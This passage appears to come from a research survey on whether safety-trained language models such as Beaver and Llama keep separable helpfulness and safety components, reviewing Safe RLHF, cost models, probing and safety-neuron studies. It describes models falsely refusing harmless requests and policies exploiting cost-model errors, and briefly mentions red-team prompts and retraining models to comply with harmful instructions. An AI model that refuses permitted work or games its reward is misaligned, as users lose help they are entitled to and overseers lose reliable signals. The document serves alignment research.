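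The moving weight was only one cause of these gains. Each round used new comparisons and newly trained reward and cost models. Before the second and third rounds, researchers also attacked the latest model and added the successful prompts to the prompt set. Each round after the first used the previous round's policy as its reference, so the KL penalty in the third round discouraged the model from losing the caution it had learned in the first two. If every round had reached its optimum, Beaver-v3's log-odds would contain six terms, one from each of the three reward models and three cost models. Even if Beaver-v3 had a clean internal safety component, that component would therefore not come from a single score.

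Annotators also agreed with one another more often when they ranked helpfulness and safety separately (69.00% and 66.53%) than when they gave one overall preference (61.65%). Training on the overall preferences improved helpfulness but did much less for harmlessness. The comparison with Safe RLHF changes both the annotation and the training method, so it doesn't isolate the effect of either.

When a tester asked Beaver-v1 about the ideal murder weapon, the model refused, discussed which weapons would suit the purpose, and then refused again. Dai and colleagues describe such partly harmful refusals as an intermediate state on the way to improving both objectives. Beaver-v3 declined and suggested contacting the police or a crisis centre. Beaver-v1's reply is weak evidence that a drive to help was still active and in conflict with a drive to avoid harm, because it also fits a policy that had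 learned the opening and closing phrases of a refusal before it learned to leave out the content in between.

### Why fixed weights did worse

Dai and colleagues also trained with the fixed reward R − νC, setting ν to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100 in separate runs. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with Alpaca's. The two lowest weights and the three highest improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results but fell short of Safe RLHF.

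This is puzzling if Safe RLHF is a weighted sum at every moment. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, prove that with a KL penalty, and a safety requirement that some policy can more than satisfy, one fixed weight λ* has the constrained problem's solution as its best policy. The weight can even be found before training. For each λ the best policy has a known formula, so the value it achieves does too:

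D(λ) = β E_x log E_y exp[(r(x, y) + λ h(x, y)) / β]

Here y comes from the reference policy, and h is the safety score minus the level the developer requires. D is convex, and λ* is the non-negative value that minimises it. Huang and colleagues estimated λ* from 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and then trained the model once.

This result requires the KL penalty. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give an example without one, in which an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two places and as much as possible in a third. Choosing at random between the two available moves is optimal, but no fixed weighting of the rewards ensures that the agent learns to do so. Under a suitable weighting, many policies tie, including some that visit one of the places too rarely, and training with a moving multiplier isn't guaranteed to settle on the right one. The KL penalty prevents such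 ties by giving each λ a single best policy.

So another fixed weight might have worked, even though the seven that the team tried failed. The best one may lie between those values, and results can be very sensitive to the choice. A fixed weight also has to suit the whole run, whereas Safe RLHF can raise the weight on safety while the policy is often harmful and lower it later. This may give a better result when training stops well short of the optimum. Lowering the weight could also reduce the policy's incentive to exploit errors in the cost model.

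The KL penalty may also have differed. If the fixed-weight runs used the reward as printed, without dividing it, a weight of 100 would make each point of cost count for 1,000 in the optimal log-odds, while under Safe RLHF it can't count for more than 20. At a weight of 1 the two methods have the same optimum, so a different KL penalty can't explain why that weight did worse.

GPT-4 may also be a poor judge of the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* reports that GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the two qualities had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for scores from separate reward and cost models. GPT-4 may have blended the two qualities in the same way.

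Later experiments suggest that a well-chosen fixed weight can compete with one that moves during training. Huang and colleagues trained models from the same Alpaca starting point with a range of fixed weights. They report that these models had the best trade-off among the methods they compared, which included Beaver-v1, and that their advance estimates predicted the gains in safety well. They trained on preferences generated from the combined score and didn't use PPO, so the weight wasn't the only difference from Beaver-v1.

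Evidence from outside language models is mixed on whether moving the weight helps. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots on eight tasks with 25 fixed weights, then compared the best fixed weight with two rules for moving it. No method was consistently best. In one task, the best fixed weight earned the highest return under a cost limit of 10 (43.4, against 42.4 and 41.3 for the moving rules), but one of the moving rules did best under a limit of 25 (46.1, against 45.2 for the best fixed weight). Moving the weight seems to be mainly a convenient way to search for a good balance in a single run. Its success is not evidence that the finished policy contains a component that a fixed sum would have omitted.

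### Averages that hide unsafe answers

A policy's average cost can meet the limit even when some of its responses exceed it. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, one response has a cost of −10 and another a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the policy satisfies a limit of zero even though the second response is unsafe.

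The unsafe response still incurs a penalty of λ times its own cost. But λ falls while the average cost is under the limit, so the penalty shrinks for every response, including the unsafe ones. λ also depends on the mix of prompts. If dangerous prompts have an average cost of 2 and make up 30% of the mix, and the rest have an average of −4, the overall average is −2.2. With a limit of zero, λ would fall even though the policy was answering dangerous prompts badly. How much caution a policy learns on dangerous prompts can therefore depend on how many harmless prompts its developers included.

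Peng and colleagues replace the average cost with the average of max(C, 0), so that very safe answers can't offset unsafe ones. Their method, RePO, trains only for helpfulness on responses that the cost model considers safe. On the others it trains for helpfulness minus λ times cost, divided by 1 + λ, and λ never falls. They compared it with Safe RLHF on two small models:

| Model and training | Average cost | Safe, according to the cost model | Safe, according to GPT-4 | Change in helpfulness score |
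|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% | |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, before | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% | |
| Llama 3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% | −1.20 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% | +0.16 |

In the Safe RLHF rows, both average costs are far below zero, yet the cost model still rated 9% of one model's answers and 23% of the other's as unsafe. That cost model also supplied the training signal, but GPT-4 ranked the methods in the same order.

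In theory, RePO's reward is R − λ max(C, 0). It has one term for each component, so its optimum has additive inheritance, with a safety term that is constant across safe responses. But the training program divides the reward by 1 + λ only for unsafe responses, so an extra point of helpfulness counts for less in an unsafe response than in a safe one. This makes the signal partly a gate.

### A fixed penalty and a different cost model

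Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, stop updating λ but keep the limit on average cost. They maximise

J_R − λ max(J_C, 0)

with λ fixed. Despite the fixed penalty, this isn't a fixed weighted sum. While the average cost is over the limit, the policy trains on helpfulness minus λ times cost. Once it is under the limit, the policy trains on helpfulness alone. The weight on safety still moves during training, but only between λ and zero, and two values are enough to recover both components from the training history.

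A large enough penalty also limits the violation. Pandit and colleagues state that the best policy exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest absolute value of a helpfulness score. This holds for scores between 0 and R_max. If scores can be as low as −R_max, removing the violation could reduce helpfulness by twice as much, so λ has to be twice as large. In both cases the guarantee applies only to the average over answers, so safe answers can still compensate for unsafe ones.

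Pandit and colleagues' criticism of the cost model bears more directly on inheritance. A prompt with K responses has K safety labels but K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, and the comparisons can outweigh the labels, so the cost model may give a safe response a positive cost only because the other responses were safer. They also found that words such as "dangerous" and "unethical" raised the cost of harmless answers. One response refused to help someone obtain government data, calling the idea dangerous and unethical, and the cost model scored it as unsafe.

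The original cost model rated only 94 of 1,000 answers from a Safe RLHF model as safe. A replacement that Pandit and colleagues trained on labels alone rated 786 as safe, and human experts agreed that 714 of those were. Dai and colleagues had reported that their cost models told safe answers from harmful ones with 85% to 96% accuracy, but they tested them on their own preference data. The later test set included many prompts designed to defeat safety training.

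If this criticism is right, a policy that faithfully inherited the safety component would have learned to avoid whatever the cost model penalised, including certain words in good refusals, and might not have learned to avoid harm itself. A researcher who looked only for an internal representation of harm might then wrongly conclude that the policy had inherited nothing.

People who compared answers to 1,172 prompts judged the new method's answer more harmless than Safe RLHF's in 677 cases and less harmless in 455. They also judged it more helpful in 602 cases and less helpful in 503. Because Pandit and colleagues changed the cost model and the penalty together, we can't tell from these results how much the fixed penalty contributed.

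### Keeping the safety score outside the policy

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (LARA) moves the trade-off from training to decoding, when the model generates its answer, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The developer uses a small set of prompts to find the λ at which average cost just meets the limit, much as Huang and colleagues do before training. In the simplest version, the model then writes several answers to each prompt, and the program returns the one with the highest R − λC.

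For a version of Llama 3.2-3B, the calibrated λ was 0.6. Lower values violated the limit, and higher ones reduced helpfulness for more safety than the limit required. A developer can change λ at any time without retraining, and removing the cost model removes its effect completely. The safety component stays in the system around the policy, so the policy has inherited nothing from the cost model.

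Safe RLHF still had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods in the LARA experiments, as measured by the reward and cost models and by the GPT judge. One likely reason is that choosing among a few answers can't help when all are poor, whereas training can make a rare good answer common.

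## What has been found in trained models

In LARA, the safety score stays separate from the policy, so a developer can identify it directly. If a policy is trained on both scores, researchers have to look for traces of them in its activations or infer them from its choices. Most available studies examine reward models or policies trained for one aim at a time, so they offer only indirect evidence about whether a policy inherits the reward's components.

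### Probing a policy for its feedback

*Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (Marks, Abdullah et al., 2023) reports the most direct search for a reward inside a policy. The researchers trained small language models on known feedback, then trained probes to predict that feedback from the models' activations. In one task, the reward for a film review was the sum of its words' sentiment ratings, scaled down and capped. The ratings came from a published list, so the researchers knew what each word contributed.

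The probes recovered little of the detail. Kendall's tau between predicted and true ratings was 0.093 for the best of three models, where 1 means the two orderings match and 0 means they are unrelated. For the other two models it was 0.042 and 0.023, which could easily be chance. But the probes got the sign right for 76% to 82% of positive words and 84% to 92% of negative ones. They also did better on words that the policy wrote often, which makes sense because a policy gets feedback only on what it writes.

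Other models in the study learned by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. Some learned from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset with separate parts for helpfulness and harmlessness, and others learned to prefer toxic replies. For these models, the probes only had to distinguish favoured from disfavoured text, and they were at least 99.8% accurate.

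That accuracy is less impressive than it looks because the test texts differed in how toxic, dangerous or biased they were, and a language model can probably represent those differences before feedback training. In the sentiment task, Marks and colleagues' baseline was a probe with random weights rather than the model before feedback training. Their causal test gave weaker results. Switching off features that GPT-4 had described as relevant to sentiment lowered average reward from 1.95 to 1.69 in one model and from 2.07 to 1.96 in another, and left it at 1.43 in the third.

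This is modest evidence that a policy can carry an internal trace of a single reward. The HH-RLHF models are closer to the two-component case, because their data favoured both helpful and harmless replies. But the probes for those models tested only for toxicity, danger and bias, not helpfulness, so the experiment can't show whether the two aims left separate traces.

### Neurons that carry safety training

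Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for the parts of a policy that safety training changes. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B on ordinary conversations, then trained each with DPO on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. They ran the versions from before and after DPO on the same text and ranked the neurons, here the units in the feed-forward layers, by how much their activations differed.

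To test whether the top-ranked neurons mattered, the researchers let the less safe version write a reply. At every token, they replaced those neurons' activations with the values the safety-trained version computed for the same text. Replacing about 20,000 neurons (5.7% of the total in Llama 2, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma) restored over 90% of the safety-trained model's performance. Replacing random neurons, matched layer by layer, had no effect. When the researchers repeated the training with five random seeds, the lists of neurons overlapped by more than 95%.

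The 90% figure depends on how it is calculated. Chen and colleagues measured safety with the cost model from Safe RLHF, on which lower scores are safer. For Llama 2 on one set of prompts, the average cost was −2.4 before safety training, −12.0 with the replaced activations and −11.8 after safety training, so the replacement restored the full improvement. Across three models and four sets of prompts, however, it restored between 67% and 104% of the improvement from safety training. The revised version, *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2025), still gives the headline result as over 90% of safety performance from about 5% of neurons.

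Chen and colleagues then repeated the search with preference data about helpfulness, reasoning and information extraction. The rankings for safety and helpfulness were strongly correlated, and both were much less correlated with the other rankings. About 15,000 neurons were important for both safety and helpfulness. If each list of important neurons had 20,000 neurons, two random lists of that size would share only about 600 to 1,100.

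The team next copied the activations of these shared neurons between two policies, one trained only for safety and one trained only for helpfulness:

| Model | Direction of copying | Change in cost (lower is safer) | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Helpful policy to safe policy | +9.7 | +9.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | Safe policy to helpful policy | −12.9 | −3.5 |
| Mistral 7B | Helpful policy to safe policy | +7.4 | +7.3 |
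| Mistral 7B | Safe policy to helpful policy | −11.9 | −1.1 |
| Gemma 7B | Helpful policy to safe policy | +2.8 | +2.1 |
| Gemma 7B | Safe policy to helpful policy | −8.3 | −2.9 |

Every copy improved one score and worsened the other. Chen and colleagues conclude that safety and helpfulness require different activations in the same neurons, and that this is why training for one tends to reduce the other.

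These experiments bear on mechanistic inheritance, which requires that an experimenter be able to change one component without changing the other. Copying the shared activations didn't meet that requirement, but neither policy had been trained on a combined reward. Training only for safety doesn't reward a policy for finding activations that also serve helpfulness, so the conflict between these two policies doesn't show that a single policy trained for both would have the same conflict.

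The training method is another limit. Chen and colleagues used a technique that only rescales existing activations and leaves the original parameters unchanged, so training could not build new parts. Rescaling also tends to change strongly active neurons more than weakly active ones, whatever the training objective. This might explain some of the overlap, but it can't easily explain all of it, because the reasoning data produced a rather different list.

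In *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use another method and find fewer safety neurons, in different places. These neurons make up under 1% of a model's parameters and are mostly in early layers. Training only them cut a harmfulness score from 65.5 to 2.0 for Llama 3 8B and from 70.8 to 4.5 for Mistral 7B. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues also protect safety during later training by keeping the safety neurons separate from the ones that support the model's general abilities. Training a small part of a network can therefore be enough to make it safer, but which neurons are identified as safety neurons seems to depend partly on the method used to find them.

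### Two aims in one reward model

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained networks on helpfulness and harmlessness at once, though these were reward models rather than policies. They took six small language models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families and trained three kinds of reward model from each: one on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, one on the harmlessness part, and one on both. With three random seeds, that made 54 reward models.

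The mixed models often did worse than the specialists. Tanwar and Atanasova define retention as the share of test items that at least one specialist got right and that the mixed model also got right. Retention averaged 0.567 on helpfulness tasks and 0.623 on harmlessness tasks. It was highest for simple behaviour, at 0.96 on one set of ordinary instructions and 0.87 on refusing offensive requests. It was only about 0.24 on some tests designed to detect answers that only look helpful.

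Retention is a harsh measure because it compares the mixed model with an ideal that always matches the correct specialist. The specialists often disagree, and when they disagree about which of two responses is better, one of them is right. On dangerous requests where the right choice was a refusal, the harmlessness model was right 95.8% of the time, the helpfulness model 0.2%, and the mixed model 41.6%. Even so, 41.6% is a poor result for a model whose training data included harmlessness.

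Tanwar and Atanasova set the most active tenth of neurons in each model to zero. In the harmlessness models, this lowered accuracy on harmlessness tasks by about 12 points on average and slightly raised it on helpfulness tasks. In the helpfulness models, it lowered accuracy on helpfulness tasks by 7 points and raised it on harmlessness tasks by about 5. They infer that the neurons for each aim also reduce performance on the other.

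The individual tasks suggest a simpler explanation:

| Task | Harmlessness models, before and after | Helpfulness models, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse dangerous requests | 95.8% → 71.9% | 0.2% → 14.1% |
| Refuse when a refusal is right | 98.7% → 71.2% | 11.5% → 27.5% |
| Answer when an answer is right | 5.8% → 32.8% | 91.4% → 70.1% |
| Follow easy instructions | 17.8% → 35.4% | 87.4% → 69.0% |

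In all eight cases accuracy moved toward 50%, the rate expected from guessing between two responses. Damaging a model that is nearly always wrong will usually make it right more often. Tanwar and Atanasova also found that scores bunched around zero after the intervention, as one would expect if the models had lost much of their signal. The neurons clearly affect accuracy, but these results are weak evidence that they suppress a competing ability.

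The experiments on shared neurons are more informative. About 50% of the neurons on at least one specialist's list were on both, compared with 30% for random neurons drawn from the same layers. When the researchers switched off the shared neurons in the mixed models, accuracy fell by 10.0 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. Switching off the neurons on only one specialist's list never lowered accuracy by more than 1.2 points. An overlap of 50% would make the shared group only about twice as large as either single-list group, so its size alone doesn't explain the difference.

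Finally, they copied the shared neurons' activations from each specialist into the mixed model. They scored a task +1 if both copies changed accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they changed it in opposite directions. The average was −0.5 on harmlessness tasks, compared with +0.375 for random neurons, and −0.039 on helpfulness tasks, compared with +0.088. The two specialists' activations therefore tended to change accuracy in opposite directions on harmlessness tasks, but showed little pattern on helpfulness tasks. There were only eight harmlessness tasks, so a few sign changes would shift that average considerably.

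A reward model with a separate output for each component can still mix them. ArmoRM, a public reward model, has 19 outputs with labels such as helpfulness, safety and honesty, and a small network that weights them based on the prompt. Tests in 2026 on 1,600 responses from HH-RLHF found a rank correlation of 0.71 between the helpfulness and safety scores and 0.86 between safety and honesty. The outputs read the model's last layer in nearly perpendicular directions, so most of the correlation must come from that layer's activations. The activations may reflect the responses themselves, since a good response is often good in several ways.

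The mixing persisted in a more controlled comparison. In about 200 pairs, human raters had found one response clearly more helpful and the two roughly equal in correctness, coherence, complexity and length. ArmoRM's safety output scored the more helpful response higher 71% of the time, and its helpfulness output did so 67% of the time. The raters didn't score safety, so the more helpful responses may also have been safer. On dangerous or offensive requests that called for a refusal, the safety output was right 87% to 95% of the time, so it does measure something close to safety.

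The reward-model results affect the standard for judging whether a policy has inherited the reward's components. If a safety score already reflects much of what makes a reply helpful, a policy with overlapping parts for safety and helpfulness may have learned the components faithfully. The results don't show what a policy inherits, because two policies trained on the same reward model could be organised quite differently.

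### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

A policy can recognise danger without acting on it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token before the reply, which comes after some formatting markers. The paper focused mainly on harmful requests that the model answered and harmless requests that it refused.

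At the end of the request, the activations grouped by harmfulness, so harmful requests that the model went on to answer looked like other harmful requests. Just before the reply, the activations grouped by whether the model was about to answer or refuse, and those same requests looked like the harmless ones that the model answers. Harmless requests that the model refused looked harmless at first and then like other refused requests. False refusals such as Llama 2's may therefore occur even when the model represents the request as harmless.

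Zhao, Huang and colleagues also intervened on the activations to test whether they affect the model's behavior, which a probe-like result can't show. They computed a harmfulness direction from activations at the end of the request and a refusal direction from activations just before the reply. Adding either direction to the activations for a harmless request made the model refuse. To distinguish the two directions, they appended a question about whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction usually left it at "No".

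Changing the model's estimate of harm therefore changes whether it refuses, but pushing it to refuse mostly leaves that estimate unchanged. *HARC* (2026) finds a compatible structure in Llama 3.1 8B, where the harm and refusal directions diverge most in the late layers, and reports that the structure recurs in five model families.

This is some of the best evidence that safety-related behaviour in a policy has separable internal parts. The experiments separate detecting harm from refusing, but both belong to safety, so they don't show that the safety component is separable from the helpfulness component. The results are consistent with a gated policy, in which a detector of dangerous content controls refusal, but they are equally consistent with a policy trained on a summed reward, since that policy also needs to detect danger.

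The detector's origin is also uncertain. When the researchers retrained models to accept harmful instructions, the harmfulness signal stayed largely the same. This suggests that the signal doesn't depend on the reward for refusing, and the model may well have acquired it in pretraining, from text about crimes, weapons and accidents. If so, the model could already recognise harm, and the reward taught it only how to respond.

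*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) provides similar evidence. Its artificial prompts pair a task, such as "design", with a harmless or dangerous object, such as a cycle or a bomb, much like the prompts of the two-feature policy. The three kinds of safety training it examines, including DPO, make only minimal changes to the weights of the model's feed-forward layers, and such small changes are enough if the network can already distinguish a bomb from a cycle.

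The most interesting cases for motivational inheritance are the harmful requests that the model answers. Goldstein and Levinstein's standard requires an internal state that represents harm and still steers the policy when it complies with such a request. Zhao, Huang and colleagues found a state that represents harm in these cases, but its presence doesn't show that it steers the policy. An experimenter could test this by removing the harmfulness direction while the model answers a harmful request. If the answer then lost its warnings or became more detailed, the direction had been affecting the reply even though the model complied.

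### Safety training followed by helpfulness training

If safety and helpfulness occupied separate parts of a policy, one might expect later training on helpfulness to leave safety intact. In ordinary chat, further training often erodes safety, even when the new data is harmless. But Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, found that the effects of safety training may persist through later helpfulness training in models that act through software tools.

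The test was ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools. Most are legitimate requests that carry some risk. In one, a user asks to increase a patient's metformin dose but doesn't say to what. Before Plaut's training, Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and entered it in the record. After safety training, it asked the user for the dose. An evaluator model scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness.

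Plaut trained four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with DPO on safety, on helpfulness, on one and then the other, and on the average of the two scores. The training pairs came from half of the tasks and the tests from the other half, and a different evaluator scored the results. Safety persistence measures how much of the safety gain remains after helpfulness training:

[safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness training alone] / [safety after safety training alone − safety after helpfulness training alone]

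A value of 1 means the helpfulness stage removed none of the safety training's effect, and 0 means it removed all of it. The average was 0.84 at both strengths of the KL penalty, and individual models ranged from 0.64 to 1.05. When safety training came after helpfulness training, the corresponding figure for helpfulness was 0.11 at one strength and 0.04 at the other, neither clearly different from zero.

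The way Plaut selected pairs may explain much of this asymmetry. Each training pair had to differ by at least 2 points on the score being trained. In Plaut's list of typical scores, an agent that notices missing information and offers the user clear options gets 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness, while one that completes the task unsafely gets 0 or 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. The safety data would therefore contain many pairs that favour asking over acting, but the helpfulness data would contain few that favour acting over asking, because the helpfulness gap is only 1 point. A model that had learned to ask would keep asking, whether or not the network represented safety separately.

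Another possible explanation is that the helpfulness training was ineffective, which Plaut doubts but doesn't rule out. The experiments also cover only one benchmark and one training method, and adjust a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network.

Across all the training runs, safety and helpfulness moved in opposite directions, close to a straight line (R² = 0.77, so changes in one account for 77% of the variation in changes in the other). Training on the average of the two scores produced another point on the same line. An agent can do better by using its tools to find the missing information and then acting, which typically earns 3 on both scores. GPT-5.1 scored 2.60 for helpfulness and 2.51 for safety under one of the evaluators.

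The runs on the average score come closest to testing a summed reward, since they use an equal-weight sum of two known components. But a policy could learn very little from their data about trading one component against the other. The two attempts in each pair had to differ by at least 2 points on average, which means at least 4 in total, and neither score can differ by more than 3. The preferred attempt in every pair was therefore at least 1 point better on both safety and helpfulness. This selection removed every pair in which the components disagreed, much as GD²PO's strict filter does. It also left far fewer pairs than the other runs had, which Plaut suggests might explain the unimpressive result.

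All of this evidence concerns behavioural inheritance. Safety training changed what the agents did on new tasks, and the change usually lasted. The straight line is mild evidence that training changed a single tendency, something like willingness to act without checking, but two separate tendencies could also change together if the training data linked them.

A model's behaviour can also change while the internal component behind it remains. Yisen Wang argues in *Finding & Reactivating Safety Mechanisms of Post-Trained LLMs* that later training masks a model's safety without erasing it, and describes a lightweight way to restore it. If that is right, some models that have become less safe resemble the gated network in which one part cancels another's effect. A persistence score based on behaviour would be low for such a model even though its safety component was intact.

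### Recovering weights from choices

Some researchers try to infer a model's components from its outputs. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies a formula that psychologists use to explain polite speech. In a typical scenario, someone has baked a cake, an expert privately gives it one star out of five, and the baker asks how it tasted. The language model picks one of eight phrases (four descriptive words and their negations).

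The formula gives each phrase a total value:

w₁ × information + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × presentation

Information is higher when the listener can work out the true rating from the phrase. Kindness is higher when the phrase suggests a good rating. Presentation is higher when the phrase makes clear what balance of honesty and kindness the speaker wants to project. The chance of choosing a phrase rises exponentially with its total value. Murthy and colleagues inferred the weights that best explain many such choices.

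The inferred weight on information rose when a prompt asked models to be informative and fell when it asked them to make the listener feel good. People given the same goals shifted in similar ways but less sharply. Models that reason before answering also projected a higher weight on information than versions that don't, and even a small amount of reasoning produced the difference.

Murthy and colleagues also tracked how the weights changed during training. They trained a Qwen and a Llama base model on each of two feedback datasets, using both DPO and PPO. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. HH-RLHF led to more weight on kindness, and UltraFeedback, which emphasises instruction-following and truthfulness, led to more weight on information. But the base model seemed to matter more than either the dataset or the training method. Qwen kept a higher weight on information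 than Llama throughout, and the feedback did not make the two converge.

That result supports the earlier suspicion that pretraining supplies much of what looks like inheritance. Murthy and colleagues compare the finished Qwen model with earlier checkpoints, which shows how much of its weight on being informative was already present in them.

The formula makes a phrase's log-odds a sum of one term for each value, as additive inheritance would, but the researchers assumed that form and did not test it. They checked that the fitted weights predict new choices better than random weights do (a mean squared error of 0.03 against 0.06), which is a weak test. A formula in which kindness counts only when the news is bad might have predicted the choices as well or better. As with the inequality penalties fitted to the dictator games, a good fit would not show that the network computes three terms.

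The three values also come from a theory of human politeness, not from the reward. ArmoRM supplied the reward in the PPO runs, so every response the policies produced in training had 19 labelled component scores and known weights for combining them. Murthy and colleagues did not look for those components in the policies. They found that feedback shifts a model's balance of values in a direction that fits the feedback, which is behavioural inheritance in a loose sense.

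### What shared neurons are evidence for

Chen and colleagues found that helpfulness and safety depend heavily on the same neurons, as did Tanwar and Atanasova. This could mean that the two components place separate demands on shared neurons, which is closer to how both teams describe their results, or that the components don't exist separately in the network.

A toy example shows why it is hard to choose. Suppose a network has two neurons with activations m and n. Its tendency to help depends on m + n, and its tendency to be safe depends on m − n.

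| Training | m | n | Helpfulness (m + n) | Safety (m − n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For helpfulness only | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| For safety only | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| For both | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Both neurons, m and n, affect both helpfulness and safety, so the overlap is complete. Copying the helpful model's activations into the safe one raises helpfulness by 2 and lowers safety by 2, the same pattern that Chen and colleagues found. The components are still separable, because raising m and n by the same amount changes only helpfulness, and raising m while lowering n by the same amount changes only safety. A model trained for both can be as helpful as the helpful model and as safe as the safe one.

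Suppose instead that the network has one relevant neuron, which favours answering when its activation is high and refusing when it is low. Copying its activation between specialists produces the same pattern, but there is only one component, and no activation value strengthens both tendencies at once.

Because both teams copied the activations of all the shared neurons at once, their results are consistent with either network. Overlap is strong evidence against each component having its own block of neurons, but much weaker evidence about whether each has its own direction in the activations. Separate directions would also satisfy the definition of mechanistic inheritance. To test for them, an experimenter would have to change the shared neurons' activations along one direction at a time and check whether helpfulness or safety changed without the other.

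The best evidence for the more sceptical reading comes from *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, in which Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested whether safety-related behaviour is concentrated in particular subspaces of a model, meaning sets of directions, and whether it can be separated from general-purpose learning. From experiments on five open models, they concluded that safety has no distinct directions and emerges from entangled components that matter to the model's learning in general. The first version of the paper called the subspaces "not distinct", while the later title says "not linearly distinct". The narrower claim leaves room for a separation that depends on the prompt, as a gate would.

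This is compatible with the finding that harmfulness and refusal have different directions, because a network can represent harm in its own direction and still rely on general-purpose machinery to turn that representation into a careful reply. In that case, an experimenter could remove the harm detector cleanly but could not remove all of the policy's safety behavior without also damaging its ability to write useful answers.

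The two aims seem more likely to make separate demands on shared parts of the model, because the same neurons take different values under the two kinds of training and some larger models score well on both aims. But this is only an interpretation of how specialist models differ. It is still unknown whether a single policy trained on a merged reward keeps the demands separable.

### An experiment that is still missing

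None of these studies trained a policy on a known sum or gate and then tested it for each component. Marks and colleagues probed policies for only one kind of feedback at a time. Plaut trained on a known sum but measured only behaviour. Murthy and colleagues trained on a reward with labelled components but fitted a formula with different components.

The experiment would need the trained policy, the reference policy and both reward models. Researchers would first use matched pairs of responses to check that the policy's choices follow each reward model's score. They would then look for a direction in the policy's activations that predicts each score, suppress the two directions one at a time, and repeat the search in the reference policy to see which directions were present before reward training.

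Training one policy on a sum and another on a gate, with the same prompts and reward models, would show whether the form of the reward matters. Varying the prompts would be just as important, since they determined whether the components stayed separate in the two-feature policy. Researchers could train two language models on the same summed reward, one with many harmless requests that sound dangerous and dangerous requests that sound harmless, and the other with almost none. If only the first model had separable directions, the separation would have come from the prompts rather than from the use of two reward models.
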